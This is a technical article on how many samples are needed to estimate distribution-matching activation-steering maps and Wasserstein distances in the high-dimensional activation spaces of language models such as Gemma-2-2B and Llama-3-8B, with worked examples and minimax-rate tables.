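# Sample complexity limits on estimating distribution-matching safety interventions in high dimensions

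## Steering a model by matching activation distributions

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers use it to make models less toxic or more truthful when retraining would cost too much. Some researchers treat the edit as a problem of matching distributions and look for a function that turns the distribution of activations from unwanted text into the distribution from wanted text. They have to estimate this function from examples, usually a few dozen to a few hundred, and each activation vector has thousands of coordinates, so it is unclear how accurately the examples can determine the function.

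### Activations and edits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes one vector per token, called an activation. The number of coordinates in an activation is its dimension, d. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on a family of small open models, lists 2,304 coordinates and 26 layers for the 2-billion-parameter version, Gemma-2-2B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the report on Meta's open models, lists 4,096 coordinates and 32 layers for the 8-billion-parameter version, Llama-3-8B. Both models are common test subjects for steering, and their lower dimensions make them easier cases than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 16,384 coordinates.

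A model can be written as a chain of functions, f₁, f₂ and so on, one per layer. An intervention inserts another function T between two of them. If T goes between f₁ and f₂, then f₂ receives T(a) instead of the activation a. This happens at every token the model generates. Often a strength setting λ controls the size of the edit, and f₂ receives (1 − λ)a + λT(a). At λ = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at λ = 1 it becomes T(a).

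The dimension d depends on the exact location of the edit. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), earlier work edited Gemma after its normalisation steps and Llama after the two projections inside each feed-forward block. The first projection widens the vector, to 14,336 coordinates in Llama-3-8B, so d can be well above a few thousand.

### Where the samples come from

Fitting T requires activations from both kinds of text. For toxicity, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, took 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a public collection of comments with toxicity labels, and recorded the model's activations on them. The toxic sentences are a sample from the source distribution and the non-toxic ones a sample from the target distribution, so the sample size is n = 32 texts per side. The same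 team repeated the toxicity comparison with 1,024 sentences, and used 50 per side to steer towards topics such as football or fishing. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, used 700 per side for topics. ActAdd, an early method, uses a single pair of contrasting prompts.

A sentence has many tokens and so many activations at each layer. Most methods boil these down to one vector per text, commonly the average:

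$$\bar h_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{t=1}^{K_i} h(z_i,t),$$

where h(z_i, t) is the activation at token t of text z_i, and K_i is the number of tokens. A thirty-token sentence therefore counts as one data point. (Thirty tokens from one sentence would be far from thirty independent observations anyway.)

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues tested averaging each text's token activations against alternatives on Gemma-2-2B. They had the model continue prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, counted the continuations that a toxicity classifier flagged, and checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The classifier flagged 4.17% of the unedited model's continuations, and the model scored 53.06 on MMLU. A map fitted to token averages cut the flagged share to 0.70% and lowered the MMLU score to 51.87. Using only each text's last token cut the share further, to 0.47%,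 but lowered the MMLU score to 48.49. Averaging does leave a mismatch, because the map is fitted to averages but applied to single tokens, whose activations vary more.

### Transport maps

Call the source distribution P and the target distribution Q. A transport map is a function T such that, if X is a random draw from P, then T(X) has distribution Q. There are usually infinitely many such maps, because changing which source activations go to which target activations can still produce Q. The optimal transport map is the one with the smallest average squared movement, the average of ‖T(X) − X‖² over the source. Balakrishnan, Manole and Wasserman (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps*, describe it as the most parsimonious choice. When both distributions have densities, exactly one optimal map exists. Small movements are appealing for steering because the model's later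 layers were trained on the activations they normally receive.

The Wasserstein distance W2 is the square root of that smallest average squared movement. The related distance W1 is the smallest average movement, without squaring.

A case with two coordinates and two texts per side is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the unwanted texts give activations (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the wanted texts give (1, 3) and (3, 3). Only two maps carry the one pair onto the other:

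- Send (0, 0) to (1, 3) and (4, 0) to (3, 3). Each point moves one unit sideways and three up, a squared distance of 1 + 9 = 10, so the average is 10.
- Send (0, 0) to (3, 3) and (4, 0) to (1, 3). Each point now moves three sideways and three up, a squared distance of 9 + 9 = 18, so the average is 18.

Both are transport maps, but only the uncrossed one is optimal, and W2 is √10, or about 3.16. (W1 has the same value here, because the two points move equally far.)

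This calculation did not pair particular unwanted texts with wanted ones, because the Jigsaw data does not include polite versions of its toxic comments. With true pairs, fitting T would be ordinary regression. Here we know only that T should map the distribution of unwanted activations onto the distribution of wanted ones, so we have to estimate the pairing as well.

The example gives destinations only for (0, 0) and (4, 0), but a model in use keeps producing activations that were not in the fitting sample. Mapping these new activations requires an assumption about the form of T.

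### Families of maps, from simple to rich

The simplest assumption is a constant shift, which adds the same vector to every activation. The natural choice is the difference-of-means vector, the target mean minus the source mean. In the worked example the means are (2, 0) and (2, 3), so the vector is (0, 3), and adding it moves the source points to (0, 3) and (4, 3). These points are at the right height but one unit too far out on either side. The shift accounts for 9 of the 10 units of average squared movement. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) points out that adding the difference of means is the optimal transport map if both distributions are Gaussian with equal covariances. The shift requires fitting 2,304 numbers per layer in Gemma-2-2B.

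The next map applies a separate scale and shift to each coordinate, as the Apple methods Linear-AcT and LinEAS do. Halving the first coordinate and adding 1, then adding 3 to the second coordinate, solves the example exactly. This doubles the number of parameters to 4,608 per layer. However, such a map cannot account for how coordinates vary together. For example, suppose the source points are (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and the target points are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each coordinate takes the values −1 and 1 in both sets, so matching one coordinate at a time leaves every activation unchanged, even though the two sets have no point in common.

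A full affine map, T(x) = Ax + b with a matrix A, lets each new coordinate depend on all the old ones, so it can change correlations as well as spreads. For two Gaussian distributions, the optimal map has this form and, as Balakrishnan and colleagues note, depends only on the two means and the two covariance matrices. *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* lists adding a vector, shifting the mean and deleting the component along one direction as special cases of affine maps. But A is large. In Gemma-2-2B it has 2,304² entries per layer, about 5.3 million, while 32 averaged activations contain only 73,728 numbers. In Llama-3-8B it has 16.8 million entries per layer.

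An affine map applies the same rule to every activation. If toxic text includes several kinds, such as insults and threats, a single rule may not work well for any of them. Clustered maps divide the source and target activations into separate groups, match the source groups to the target groups, and edit each activation according to the groups it is near.

The most flexible maps have unrestricted form, so the edit can vary across activation space in whatever way fits the data. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) comes close to this by moving each activation along a path whose direction depends on its current position. The derivation starts from the full source and target distributions, but fitting uses finite samples, as it does for every other family here.

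### Estimation error and approximation error

A fitted map can be wrong because of estimation error or approximation error. Estimation error is the gap between the fitted map and the best map in the chosen family, which arises because the sample is finite. Approximation error is the gap between that best map and the true optimal transport map, and more data cannot remove it. Enlarging the family normally lowers approximation error but raises estimation error.

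The tradeoff appears even in one dimension. Suppose the source activations are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target activations are Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.1. The optimal map is then T(x) = 1 + 1.1x. A fitted map's error is its average squared distance from T, taken over fresh source activations and repeated draws of the fitting sample.

The best pure shift adds 1. It differs from the optimal map by 0.1x, which gives an approximation error of 0.1² = 0.01. Estimating the shift from n texts per side adds the sampling variance of the two means, (1 + 1.21)/n, so the total error is 0.01 + 2.21/n.

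A scale and shift has no approximation error here, but it has to estimate the ratio of the two standard deviations as well as the means, and its estimation error is roughly 3.63/n.

| Texts per side | Error of the fitted shift | Error of the fitted scale and shift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.079 | 0.113 |
| 142 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

With 32 texts, the pure shift gives the better map, even though it is the wrong family. The two families do equally well at about 142 texts, and by 500 the scale and shift is clearly better. These sample sizes are all within the range that steering papers use. The crossing point depends on how much the spreads differ. If the target's standard deviation were 2, the scale and shift would be better from about seven texts on. The spreads do differ in real models. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues plotted the standard deviations of Gemma-2-2B's activations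 on toxic and non-toxic sentences and found them unequal, so a pure shift has some approximation error there. They also found that most coordinates have a single peak, and they use this to argue for stopping at a scale and a shift.

Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy. In the example, reducing the error to 0.02 takes 221 texts per side with the shift alone and about 182 with the scale and shift. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 363 with the scale and shift, but the shift alone can't reach that error with any number of texts.

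Both estimation errors above fall in proportion to 1/n, so using ten times as many texts cuts each error to a tenth. At a slower rate such as 1/√n, the same reduction would take a hundred times as many texts.

Statisticians use the minimax rate to describe the difficulty of an estimation problem without reference to a particular estimator. The rate is defined for a class of problems, such as all pairs of distributions whose optimal map is smooth to a certain degree. An estimator's worst-case error is its largest average error on any problem in the class. The minimax rate is the speed at which the smallest worst-case error achievable by any estimator falls as n grows, so no method can do better over the whole class. Its relevance to an actual model depends on the choice of class. The model's activations might be much easier to work with than the worst case, and a narrower class that still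 contains them can have a much faster rate.

### The claim about data

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues chose to scale and shift each coordinate separately partly because they were worried about sample size. They cite the "curse of dimensionality", the tendency of estimation problems to need rapidly more data as the number of coordinates grows. They acknowledge that even for their simple maps, a few hundred texts yield "a rough approximation of the true transport". Apple's April 2025 web post *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, which has the same title as the paper, says that a possibly non-linear map handling many dimensions together "would require a prohibitive amount of data" and would slow down text generation.

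The post doesn't quantify "prohibitive". It could mean ten thousand labelled sentences, which a determined team could collect, or more sentences than anyone will ever write. The number depends on what one assumes about the map and how accurate the map must be to make a noticeable difference in the model's text.

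## Estimating the distance between two distributions

Before fitting any map, a team with 32 unwanted and 32 wanted texts might want to measure how far apart the two activation distributions are. After an edit, the team could measure the distance again to check whether the edited activations have moved closer to the target. W1 and W2 are natural choices, but they are defined on the full distributions, and the team has only samples.

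The usual workaround is to treat the samples as if they were the distributions. The empirical distribution Pₙ puts weight 1/n on each of the n source activations, and Qₙ does the same for the target activations. The plug-in estimate of W1(P, Q) is then W1(Pₙ, Qₙ), and likewise for W2. With equal sample sizes, computing it means finding the one-to-one matching between the two sets of points that minimizes the total distance between pairs, or the total squared distance for W2. *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* (Papp and Sherlock, 2022) solved this matching exactly for samples of up to 1,000 points. However, the plug-in estimate can be very far from the true distance.

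### The rate on the unit cube

Start with the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from. For any P inside the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ, Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P_n,P)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt d\cdot\begin{cases} n^{-1/2} & \text{if } d=1,\\ (\log n/n)^{1/2} & \text{if } d=2,\\ n^{-1/d} & \text{if } d\ge 3.\end{cases}$$

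Here 𝔼 is the average over repeated samples, ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", and √d is the length of the cube's diagonal. By the triangle inequality, the plug-in estimate of W1(P, Q) is off by at most W1(Pₙ, P) + W1(Qₙ, Q), so the same rate bounds its error.

If an error falls as n^(−1/d), halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many samples. That is 8 times as many in three dimensions, 1,024 times as many in ten, and about 10¹²³³ times as many in 4,096, the width of Llama-3-8B. The error of a sample mean, by contrast, falls as n^(−1/2) in every dimension, so halving it always takes four times as many samples.

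Dudley established the n^(−1/d) rate for W1 in 1969. In 2015, Fournier and Guillin extended the upper bound to other Wasserstein distances, including W2 in five or more dimensions.

### Why the dimension enters the exponent

The proof builds an explicit plan for moving the probability mass of Pₙ onto P and adds up the distance moved, weighted by mass. No two points of the cube are more than √d apart, so this total is at most √d for any plan.

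We can improve on this by cutting the cube into 2ᵈ smaller cubes of side 1/2. If one of them holds 10% of P but 12% of the sample, we match 10% inside that cube, where no move is longer than √d/2, and send the surplus 2% to cubes that have too few sample points. If the sample is spread across the cubes in roughly the same proportions as P, the surpluses are small and the average distance moved is not much more than √d/2.

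Then cut each small cube in the same way, and so on for J rounds. Write 𝒞ⱼ for the set of 2^(dj) cubes of side 2⁻ʲ. Chewi and colleagues arrive at

$$W_1(P_n,P)\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}2^{-j}\sum_{C\in\mathcal C_{j+1}}|P_n(C)-P(C)|\;+\;\sqrt d\,2^{-J}.$$

The term √d·2⁻ᴶ is the error from limited resolution, since points matched inside the same smallest cube can still be that far apart. More rounds of cutting reduce this error.

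The double sum accounts for the error from random fluctuation, since by chance some cubes get more than their share of the sample. If a cube holds a fraction p of the distribution, the sample's fraction typically differs from p by at most √(p/n). These differences add up to at most √(2^(d(j+1))/n) over all 2^(d(j+1)) cubes of one size. More rounds of cutting make this bound larger because they create more cubes.

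In one dimension, the factor 2⁻ʲ shrinks faster than the misses grow, so the coarse cubes dominate and the total is of order n^(−1/2) however finely we divide the cubes. In two dimensions, the growth and the shrinkage cancel, so every scale contributes equally, which produces the logarithm. In three or more dimensions, the finest cubes dominate, and the fluctuation error is about √d·2^(J(d/2−1))/√n. It equals the resolution error when 2ᴶ = n^(1/d), where both are √d·n^(−1/d) and there are n cubes, or about one sample point per cube.

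In 4,096 dimensions, one round of cutting produces 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cubes, so 32 texts are too few for even a single round. At n = 32, the factor n^(−1/d) is 0.999, so the bound is barely below the trivial √d.

A better proof would not give a faster rate, because n points cannot be close to every part of a high-dimensional cube. Chewi and colleagues show that balls of radius proportional to √d·n^(−1/d) around the n points cover at most half of the cube's volume. If P is uniform on the cube, at least half of its mass must therefore move at least that far to reach any of the points. This holds however the n points are placed.

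Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, replace d with a measure of how many small balls it takes to cover most of the distribution. They show that Pₙ can converge to P much faster, at least at first, when the data are clustered or lie near a low-dimensional surface. If P lies inside m balls of radius Δ, in a space of diameter at most 1, they prove that the average W1(Pₙ, P) is at most 12√(m/n) for all n up to m/(2Δ)². Toxic text might well form clusters, but the constants matter at the sample sizes used for steering. With ten clusters, this bound drops below the trivial value of 1 only after 1,440 samples, and it still holds at that sample size only if the clusters' radii are below about 4% of the diameter.

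### Distributions that are far apart

W2 is easier to estimate when P and Q differ substantially. Chizat, Roussillon and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence*, proved that the error of the plug-in estimate of W2² falls as n^(−2/d) for d above 4. If the true distance is at least α, the error for W2 itself falls at the same rate, multiplied by 1/α.

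Manole and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs*, extended the result to other costs and to unbounded distributions, and they explain it with a pure shift. Suppose Q is P moved by a vector v. Match each sample point x′ to a point x of P in the cheapest way, then continue to x + v. The squared length of the whole move is

$$\|x+v-x'\|^2=\|v\|^2+2\,v\cdot(x-x')+\|x-x'\|^2 .$$

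The true squared distance is ‖v‖². The cross term averages to zero over repeated samples. The remaining term is the squared distance between the sample and its own distribution, which is of order (n^(−1/d))² = n^(−2/d).

| Dimension | Factor on n to halve an n^(−1/2) error | Factor for n^(−2/d) | Factor for n^(−1/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2,304 (Gemma-2-2B) | 4 | 6 × 10³⁴⁶ | 4 × 10⁶⁹³ |
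| 4,096 (Llama-3-8B) | 4 | 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ | 10¹²³³ |

The faster rate does not help in practice in thousands of dimensions. It also disappears when a steering team would most want it, because a good edit brings the two distributions close together, so α shrinks and 1/α grows. When the distributions coincide, the error of W2 returns to n^(−1/d). Chizat and colleagues saw both rates in simulations with d = 5.

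### Whether another estimator could do better

Although the plug-in estimate is crude, no estimator can improve on it much in the worst case over all pairs of distributions on a bounded region. Manole and Niles-Weed prove that the worst-case error of any estimator of the squared W2 is at least of order (n log n)^(−2/d). This differs from the plug-in rate only by the logarithm, which makes almost no difference in 4,096 dimensions. For W1, *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric* (2019) proves that the plug-in approach is optimal up to a factor of log log n/log n. Singh and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, similarly find that without further assumptions, the empirical distribution typically achieves the best possible rate for estimating the distribution itself.

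These results cover very irregular distributions, and smoother ones are easier to estimate. If the density of P has s square-integrable derivatives, Chewi and colleagues construct an estimate of P whose W1 error falls as n^(−(s+1)/(d+2s)). But a few derivatives help little when d is in the thousands. With d = 4,096 and s = 10, halving the error still takes about 10¹¹² times as many samples.

Rates also leave out constants, many of which depend on d in ways the theorems don't specify. Rates show how the error shrinks as n grows, but not how large it is at n = 32. That size is easier to find by calculating it for a specific distribution.

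### Thirty-two draws in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose we draw a source sample and a target sample, each of 32 points, from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, where every coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both samples come from the same distribution, so the true W2 is 0.

For a source point x and a target point y, each coordinate of x − y has variance 2, so ‖x − y‖² averages 2 × 4,096 = 8,192, with a standard deviation of only about 181. Every source point is therefore roughly 90 away from every target point, and all matchings give similar average distances. The optimal matching lowers the average squared distance by about 3%, to just under 8,000, so the empirical W2 is about 89. With 1,024 points per side, it would still be about 88.

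Shifting the target distribution by a vector of length 10 raises the true W2 from 0 to 10. The empirical squared distance rises by about 100, from about 7,970 to 8,070, so the empirical W2 rises only from 89.3 to 89.8. Someone who saw only the 89.8 could not tell whether the true distance was 0 or 10.

The error is large, but it is also very stable. Over repeated draws, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 25, mostly because the lengths of the sampled vectors vary a little. Chizat and colleagues prove a general result of this kind: on a region of diameter 1, the chance that the squared plug-in estimate strays from its own average by t or more is at most 2exp(−nt²), whatever the dimension. (The general bound is loose here. Rescaled to a region as wide as these samples, it would permit swings of more than 1,000.)

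### Subtracting a baseline

An error that hardly varies is one we can measure and subtract. Papp and Sherlock draw a second, independent sample P′ₙ from the source and compute

$$U = W_2^2(Q_n,P_n)-W_2^2(P'_n,P_n).$$

The subtracted term has a true value of 0, so any other value is sampling error. They prove that if P and Q differ only by a shift, the average of U is exactly the true squared distance at any sample size. In the Gaussian example, U averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 26, so the estimated length of the shift will usually fall between 8.6 and 11.2. This is quite good for 32 texts per sample, but it requires 32 extra source texts.

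The method relies on the two distributions having the same spread. Suppose there is no shift, but the target's coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of 1. The true squared distance is 4,096 × 0.01², or about 0.4, while U averages about −80. A 1% difference in spread is enough to hide most of the signal from a shift of length 10.

Papp and Sherlock describe when this happens. U overestimates on average if Q is more spread out than P, meaning that the optimal map from Q to P never increases the distance between two points. It underestimates on average if the roles are reversed. When Q is wider in some directions and narrower in others, neither guarantee applies. In one of their experiments, half of the source's coordinates had variance 1 and half had variance 4, while all the target's coordinates had the same variance. The error of U changed sign when the target's variance was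 about 2.5, the value at which the two distributions have equal total variance. The experiment used 10 and 100 dimensions, with sample sizes from 10 to 1,000.

One repair is to compute a target-to-target baseline as well and subtract the average of the two baselines. In the Gaussian example, this removes the false signal from a 1% difference in spread, but it also removes nearly all of the true signal. If the target's standard deviation were 2, the true squared distance would be 4,096, but the repaired estimate would average only about 110. With 32 points in 4,096 dimensions, it estimates little more than the squared distance between the means. Chizat and colleagues note that entropic versions of the distance, which subtract similar terms, also turn into the squared distance between the means with enough smoothing. They call this tradeoff "no free lunch", because making estimation easier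 reduces the ability to tell distributions apart.

### What a fall in distance can certify

If a team reports that its intervention lowered the empirical W2 between source and target activations, readers can conclude little from the size of the drop, as the Gaussian example with a shift of length 10 shows.

An intervention that exactly undoes the shift reduces the true distance from 10 to 0, but it reduces the empirical distance by only 0.6%, from 89.8 to 89.3. Replacing every source activation with the target mean reduces the empirical distance much more, to 64, even though it collapses the edited distribution to a single point and increases the true distance from 10 to 64. The empirical distance includes the scatter of both samples, so an edit can lower it just by removing variation.

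Estimating the distance on the same texts used to fit the map would be even worse, because a flexible enough map can send each of the 32 source activations exactly onto a target activation. The empirical distance would then be 0 even if the map worked poorly on new texts.

Some conclusions do hold when the distance is measured on fresh texts and compared with a baseline. Let P be the target and Q the edited source, with Qₙ a sample from Q, and Pₙ and P′ₙ two samples from P. Papp and Sherlock prove, without any assumption about the spreads, that the average of W2(Qₙ, Pₙ) − W2(P′ₙ, Pₙ), using unsquared distances, never exceeds the true W2 in absolute value. So if the edited activations are further from a target sample than a second target sample is, by more than chance would explain, at least that much mismatch remains. This guarantee can be very weak. For the unedited activations in the example,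 the lower bound is about 0.56, while the true distance is 10.

There is no comparable guarantee that an edit has succeeded. An edit can reach the target-to-target baseline because the match is perfect, or because a slightly smaller spread hides a remaining shift. U is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the remaining distance only under the strong condition on spreads, which Papp and Sherlock expect to be "typically unverifiable in practice". If the raw value falls after the edit by more than chance would explain, this shows that the edit changed the distribution of activations, but not that it moved the distribution towards the target.

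### Testing for a difference

Sometimes it is enough to know whether two distributions differ at all. A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that P = Q and rejects it if some statistic is larger than chance would explain. If the statistic is W1(Pₙ, Qₙ), chance alone produces values of order n^(−1/d). Chewi and colleagues conclude that such a test needs a sample size exponential in the dimension to have reasonable power (the probability of detecting a real difference).

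An equivalent definition of W1 helps explain this. W1(P, Q) is the largest gap between the average of f under P and its average under Q, where f can be any function whose value never changes by more than the distance its input moves. In thousands of dimensions, there are so many of these functions that some will separate any two small samples, even samples from the same distribution. A test that compares only the two means ignores every other kind of difference, but it detects shifts in the mean far more reliably.

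The exponential requirement applies to a test that must catch every difference of a given W1 size, but some differences can be much easier to detect. In the Gaussian example, a permutation test pools the 64 points, relabels them at random as source and target many times, and recomputes the squared W2 each time. After relabelling, only about half of the matched pairs join an original source point to an original target point, so the shift adds about 50 to the squared W2 instead of 100. The spread across relabellings is roughly 10, so the value under the true labelling is about five spreads higher than under a random one. The test therefore detects the shift, even though the estimated distance is off by a factor of nine.

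### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) keeps the idea of a largest gap between averages but allows far fewer functions. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity between two points. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 over distances larger than the width σ. The squared MMD is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them:

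$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. With a Gaussian kernel, it is 0 only if the distributions are identical.

Chewi and colleagues prove that if k(x, x) is at most 1, the average MMD between a sample and its own distribution is at most 1/√n. This bound is 0.18 with 32 texts, and halving it takes 128 texts, whether there are ten dimensions or 4,096. Other modified distances have similar rates. Sliced distances compare one-dimensional projections, and *Sliced Orlicz-Wasserstein* (2026) proves that plug-in estimates of one such family reach the best possible rate, which is governed by n^(−1/2). Adding Gaussian noise to both distributions before computing W1 also gives n^(−1/2), but Chewi and colleagues point out that the constant in front grows exponentially with the dimension,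 so the rate alone can be misleading.

MMD has no such constant, but real differences between distributions also become small in MMD. Chewi and colleagues make this point about the empirical distribution, which is far from P in W1 but close to it in MMD. A small MMD after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the distributions match.

The test's ability to detect a difference depends heavily on the kernel's width, σ. With σ = 1 in the Gaussian example, the similarity between two typical points is about e⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶, so every point looks unrelated to every other and the test detects nothing. A common fix is to set σ to the typical distance between points, which is about 90 here. The test can then easily detect the shift of length 10 with 32 texts per side.

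Even so, power can fall with dimension. Suppose the shift instead has length 1, σ is again the typical distance between points, and the noise is the standard deviation of the estimated squared MMD when the distributions are equal. With 32 texts per side, the signal is about 3.4 times the noise in ten dimensions, but less than a fifth of the noise in 4,096. Restoring the ratio of 3.4 in 4,096 dimensions would take about 620 texts per side, which is realistic to collect.

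## Estimating a transport map of unknown form

Steering a model requires a map that specifies where to move every activation, whereas a distance between two distributions is a single number. The most ambitious approach is to assume very little about the map's form and estimate it from the sample.

### From a matching to a map

Computing the plug-in estimate of W2 produces part of a map, because it matches each source activation in the sample to a target activation. In the example with two texts per side, the matching sends (0, 0) to (1, 3) and (4, 0) to (3, 3). However, a matching gives no destination for a point outside the sample, as Hütter and Rigollet (2019) point out in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*.

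Suppose the model produces a new activation at (1, 1). The scale and shift that solved this example agrees with the matching at both sample points and sends (1, 1) to (1.5, 4). Infinitely many other rules also agree with the matching but send (1, 1) elsewhere.

Nearest-neighbour extension is the simplest general rule. It finds the sampled source activation closest to the new one and maps the new one to that activation's partner. Here the closest to (1, 1) is (0, 0), whose partner is (1, 3), so (1, 1) maps to (1, 3). The rule has no settings to tune, but its output can take only n values. With 32 texts per side, it would replace every token's activation with one of 32 text averages.

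In thousands of dimensions, the closest sample point is usually far away. The earlier Gaussian example has 32 texts per side, 4,096 dimensions and a target shifted by a vector of length 10, so the optimal map adds that vector. The nearest-neighbour map instead sends a new activation to an almost unrelated target point, which gives an average squared error of about 8,190. Leaving every activation unchanged gives a squared error of only 100. Even with 1,024 texts per side, the nearest-neighbour error would be above 8,100.

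The sample also has no variation in most directions, since 32 points can vary in at most 31 directions around their mean. In the Gaussian example, those directions account for less than 1% of a new activation's squared distance from the mean.

### The stability theorem

How fast the nearest-neighbour map improves depends on how errors in the two distributions affect the map between them. In *Stability Bounds for Smooth Optimal Transport Maps and their Statistical Implications*, Balakrishnan and Manole (2025) prove that small changes in the distributions cause only small changes in the optimal map if the true map is regular enough. Without that regularity, a small change in the distributions could in principle change the map a lot.

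Their conditions use a fact known as Brenier's theorem. If the source has a density, the optimal map T₀ is the gradient of a convex function φ, called its potential. In one dimension, this just means that T₀ never decreases. The theorem requires constants ℓ > 0 and L such that, for all x and y,

$$\frac{\ell}{2}\|y-x\|^2\;\le\;\varphi(y)-\varphi(x)-\nabla\varphi(x)\cdot(y-x)\;\le\;\frac{L}{2}\|y-x\|^2 .$$

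The lower bound is called strong convexity and the upper bound smoothness. Together they imply that if two activations are a distance r apart, T₀ sends them to points between ℓr and Lr apart. For a pure shift, ℓ = L = 1.

Now let P̂ and Q̂ be any estimates of P and Q, and let (X, Y) be a random pair from the cheapest plan for moving P̂ onto Q̂. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|Y-T_0(X)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{L}{\ell}\,W_2^2(\hat Q,Q)+L^2\,W_2^2(\hat P,P)+2L\,W_2(\hat P,P)\,W_2(\hat Q,Q).$$

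The left side is the squared error of the fitted plan, and the right side depends only on how well we have estimated the two distributions. This theorem puts conditions only on the true map, whereas earlier proofs also required the fitted map to be regular, which is hard to guarantee.

The proof is short if we know P exactly and estimate only Q. For a source point x and a destination y, define the gap

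$$g(x,y)=\varphi(x)+\varphi^*(y)-x\cdot y,$$

where φ\*(y) is the largest value of x · y − φ(x) over all x. The gap is 0 when y = T₀(x), and the two conditions keep it between ‖y − T₀(x)‖²/2L and ‖y − T₀(x)‖²/2ℓ.

- The averages of φ(x) and φ\*(y) are the same for every plan from P to Q̂, so only the average of x · y depends on the plan. The cheapest plan makes that average as large as possible, and therefore has the smallest average gap.
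- Compare it with a plan that first applies T₀ and then moves Q onto Q̂ in the cheapest way. On average, this plan's destinations are a squared distance of W2²(Q̂, Q) from T₀(x), so its average gap is at most W2²(Q̂, Q)/2ℓ.
- The cheapest plan's average gap is no larger, and its squared error is at most 2L times that gap. Its squared error is therefore at most (L/ℓ)·W2²(Q̂, Q).

The constants can be large. For Gaussians and similar single-peaked distributions, Balakrishnan and Manole's conditions hold with ℓ equal to the target's smallest standard deviation in any direction divided by the source's largest, and L equal to the target's largest divided by the source's smallest. If both distributions have standard deviations from 0.1 to 10, then ℓ = 0.01 and L = 100, and the theorem multiplies the squared error in each distribution by 10,000.

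### The rate for nearest neighbours

If P̂ and Q̂ are the samples themselves, their squared W2 errors are of order n^(−2/d) in five or more dimensions, so the matching's error at the sample points is of that order too. When the matching is extended to new activations, its error also depends on two other quantities. The first is the average squared distance from a new activation to its nearest sample point, which is also of order n^(−2/d). The second is the largest share of the source distribution that has the same nearest sample point. An error at a sample point affects the whole share nearest to it, but this share is at most of order (log n)/n.

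Balakrishnan and Manole combine these into a bound for the whole nearest-neighbour map T̂:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat T(X)-T_0(X)\|^2\;\le\;C\,n^{-2/d}\log n ,$$

where X is a new source activation. The bound requires d > 4, slightly more than four finite moments, and a source that puts no positive probability on any single point. The constant C depends on d. At d = 4,096, going from 32 texts to a billion lowers the factor n^(−2/d) by less than 1%.

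Averaging over several neighbours, as in ordinary regression, would not help. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that most of the matching's error is systematic rather than random, and using more neighbours would only increase the systematic error.

The regularity conditions can also fail for ordinary distributions. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a source spread evenly over one ball and a target spread over two separate balls. The optimal map has to cut the source ball in half, so nearby points on either side of the cut end up far apart, and no finite L exists. Wanted text could plausibly have this shape if it covers several distinct topics. Delalande and Mérigot's more general theorem still applies when the source is known and has a positive density on a connected region, but it gives a squared error of order n^(−1/(3d)). Halving that error at d = 4,096 would take about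 10³⁶⁹⁹ times as many samples. It is not known whether this slower rate is the best possible.

### How much smoothness helps

A nearest-neighbour map is constant within each region and jumps between regions, so it can't take advantage of smoothness in the true map. Hütter and Rigollet worked out how much more accurate an estimator can be when the true map is smooth. They assume that the source has a density on the unit cube that stays between two positive constants. The map must satisfy the same two conditions as in the stability theorem and carry the cube onto itself. It must also have smoothness a, which roughly means that its derivatives up to order a exist and are bounded. The map's potential has one more derivative than the map itself.

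For the class of all such problems in two or more dimensions, the minimax rate for the squared error is

$$n^{-\frac{2a}{2a-2+d}} ,$$

up to a factor of (log n)². At a = 1 this is n^(−2/d), so the nearest-neighbour map is already about as good as possible when we assume nothing beyond the stability theorem's conditions. To reach the rate for larger a, Hütter and Rigollet build the potential from a limited number of wavelets (localised waves) and choose the combination that best fits the samples. They implemented a version of this in low dimensions.

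| Smoothness a of the map | Exponent of n at d = 4,096 | Factor on n to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0005 | 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ |
| 2 | −0.001 | 3 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 10 | −0.005 | 8 × 10⁶¹ |
| 100 | −0.047 | 3 million |
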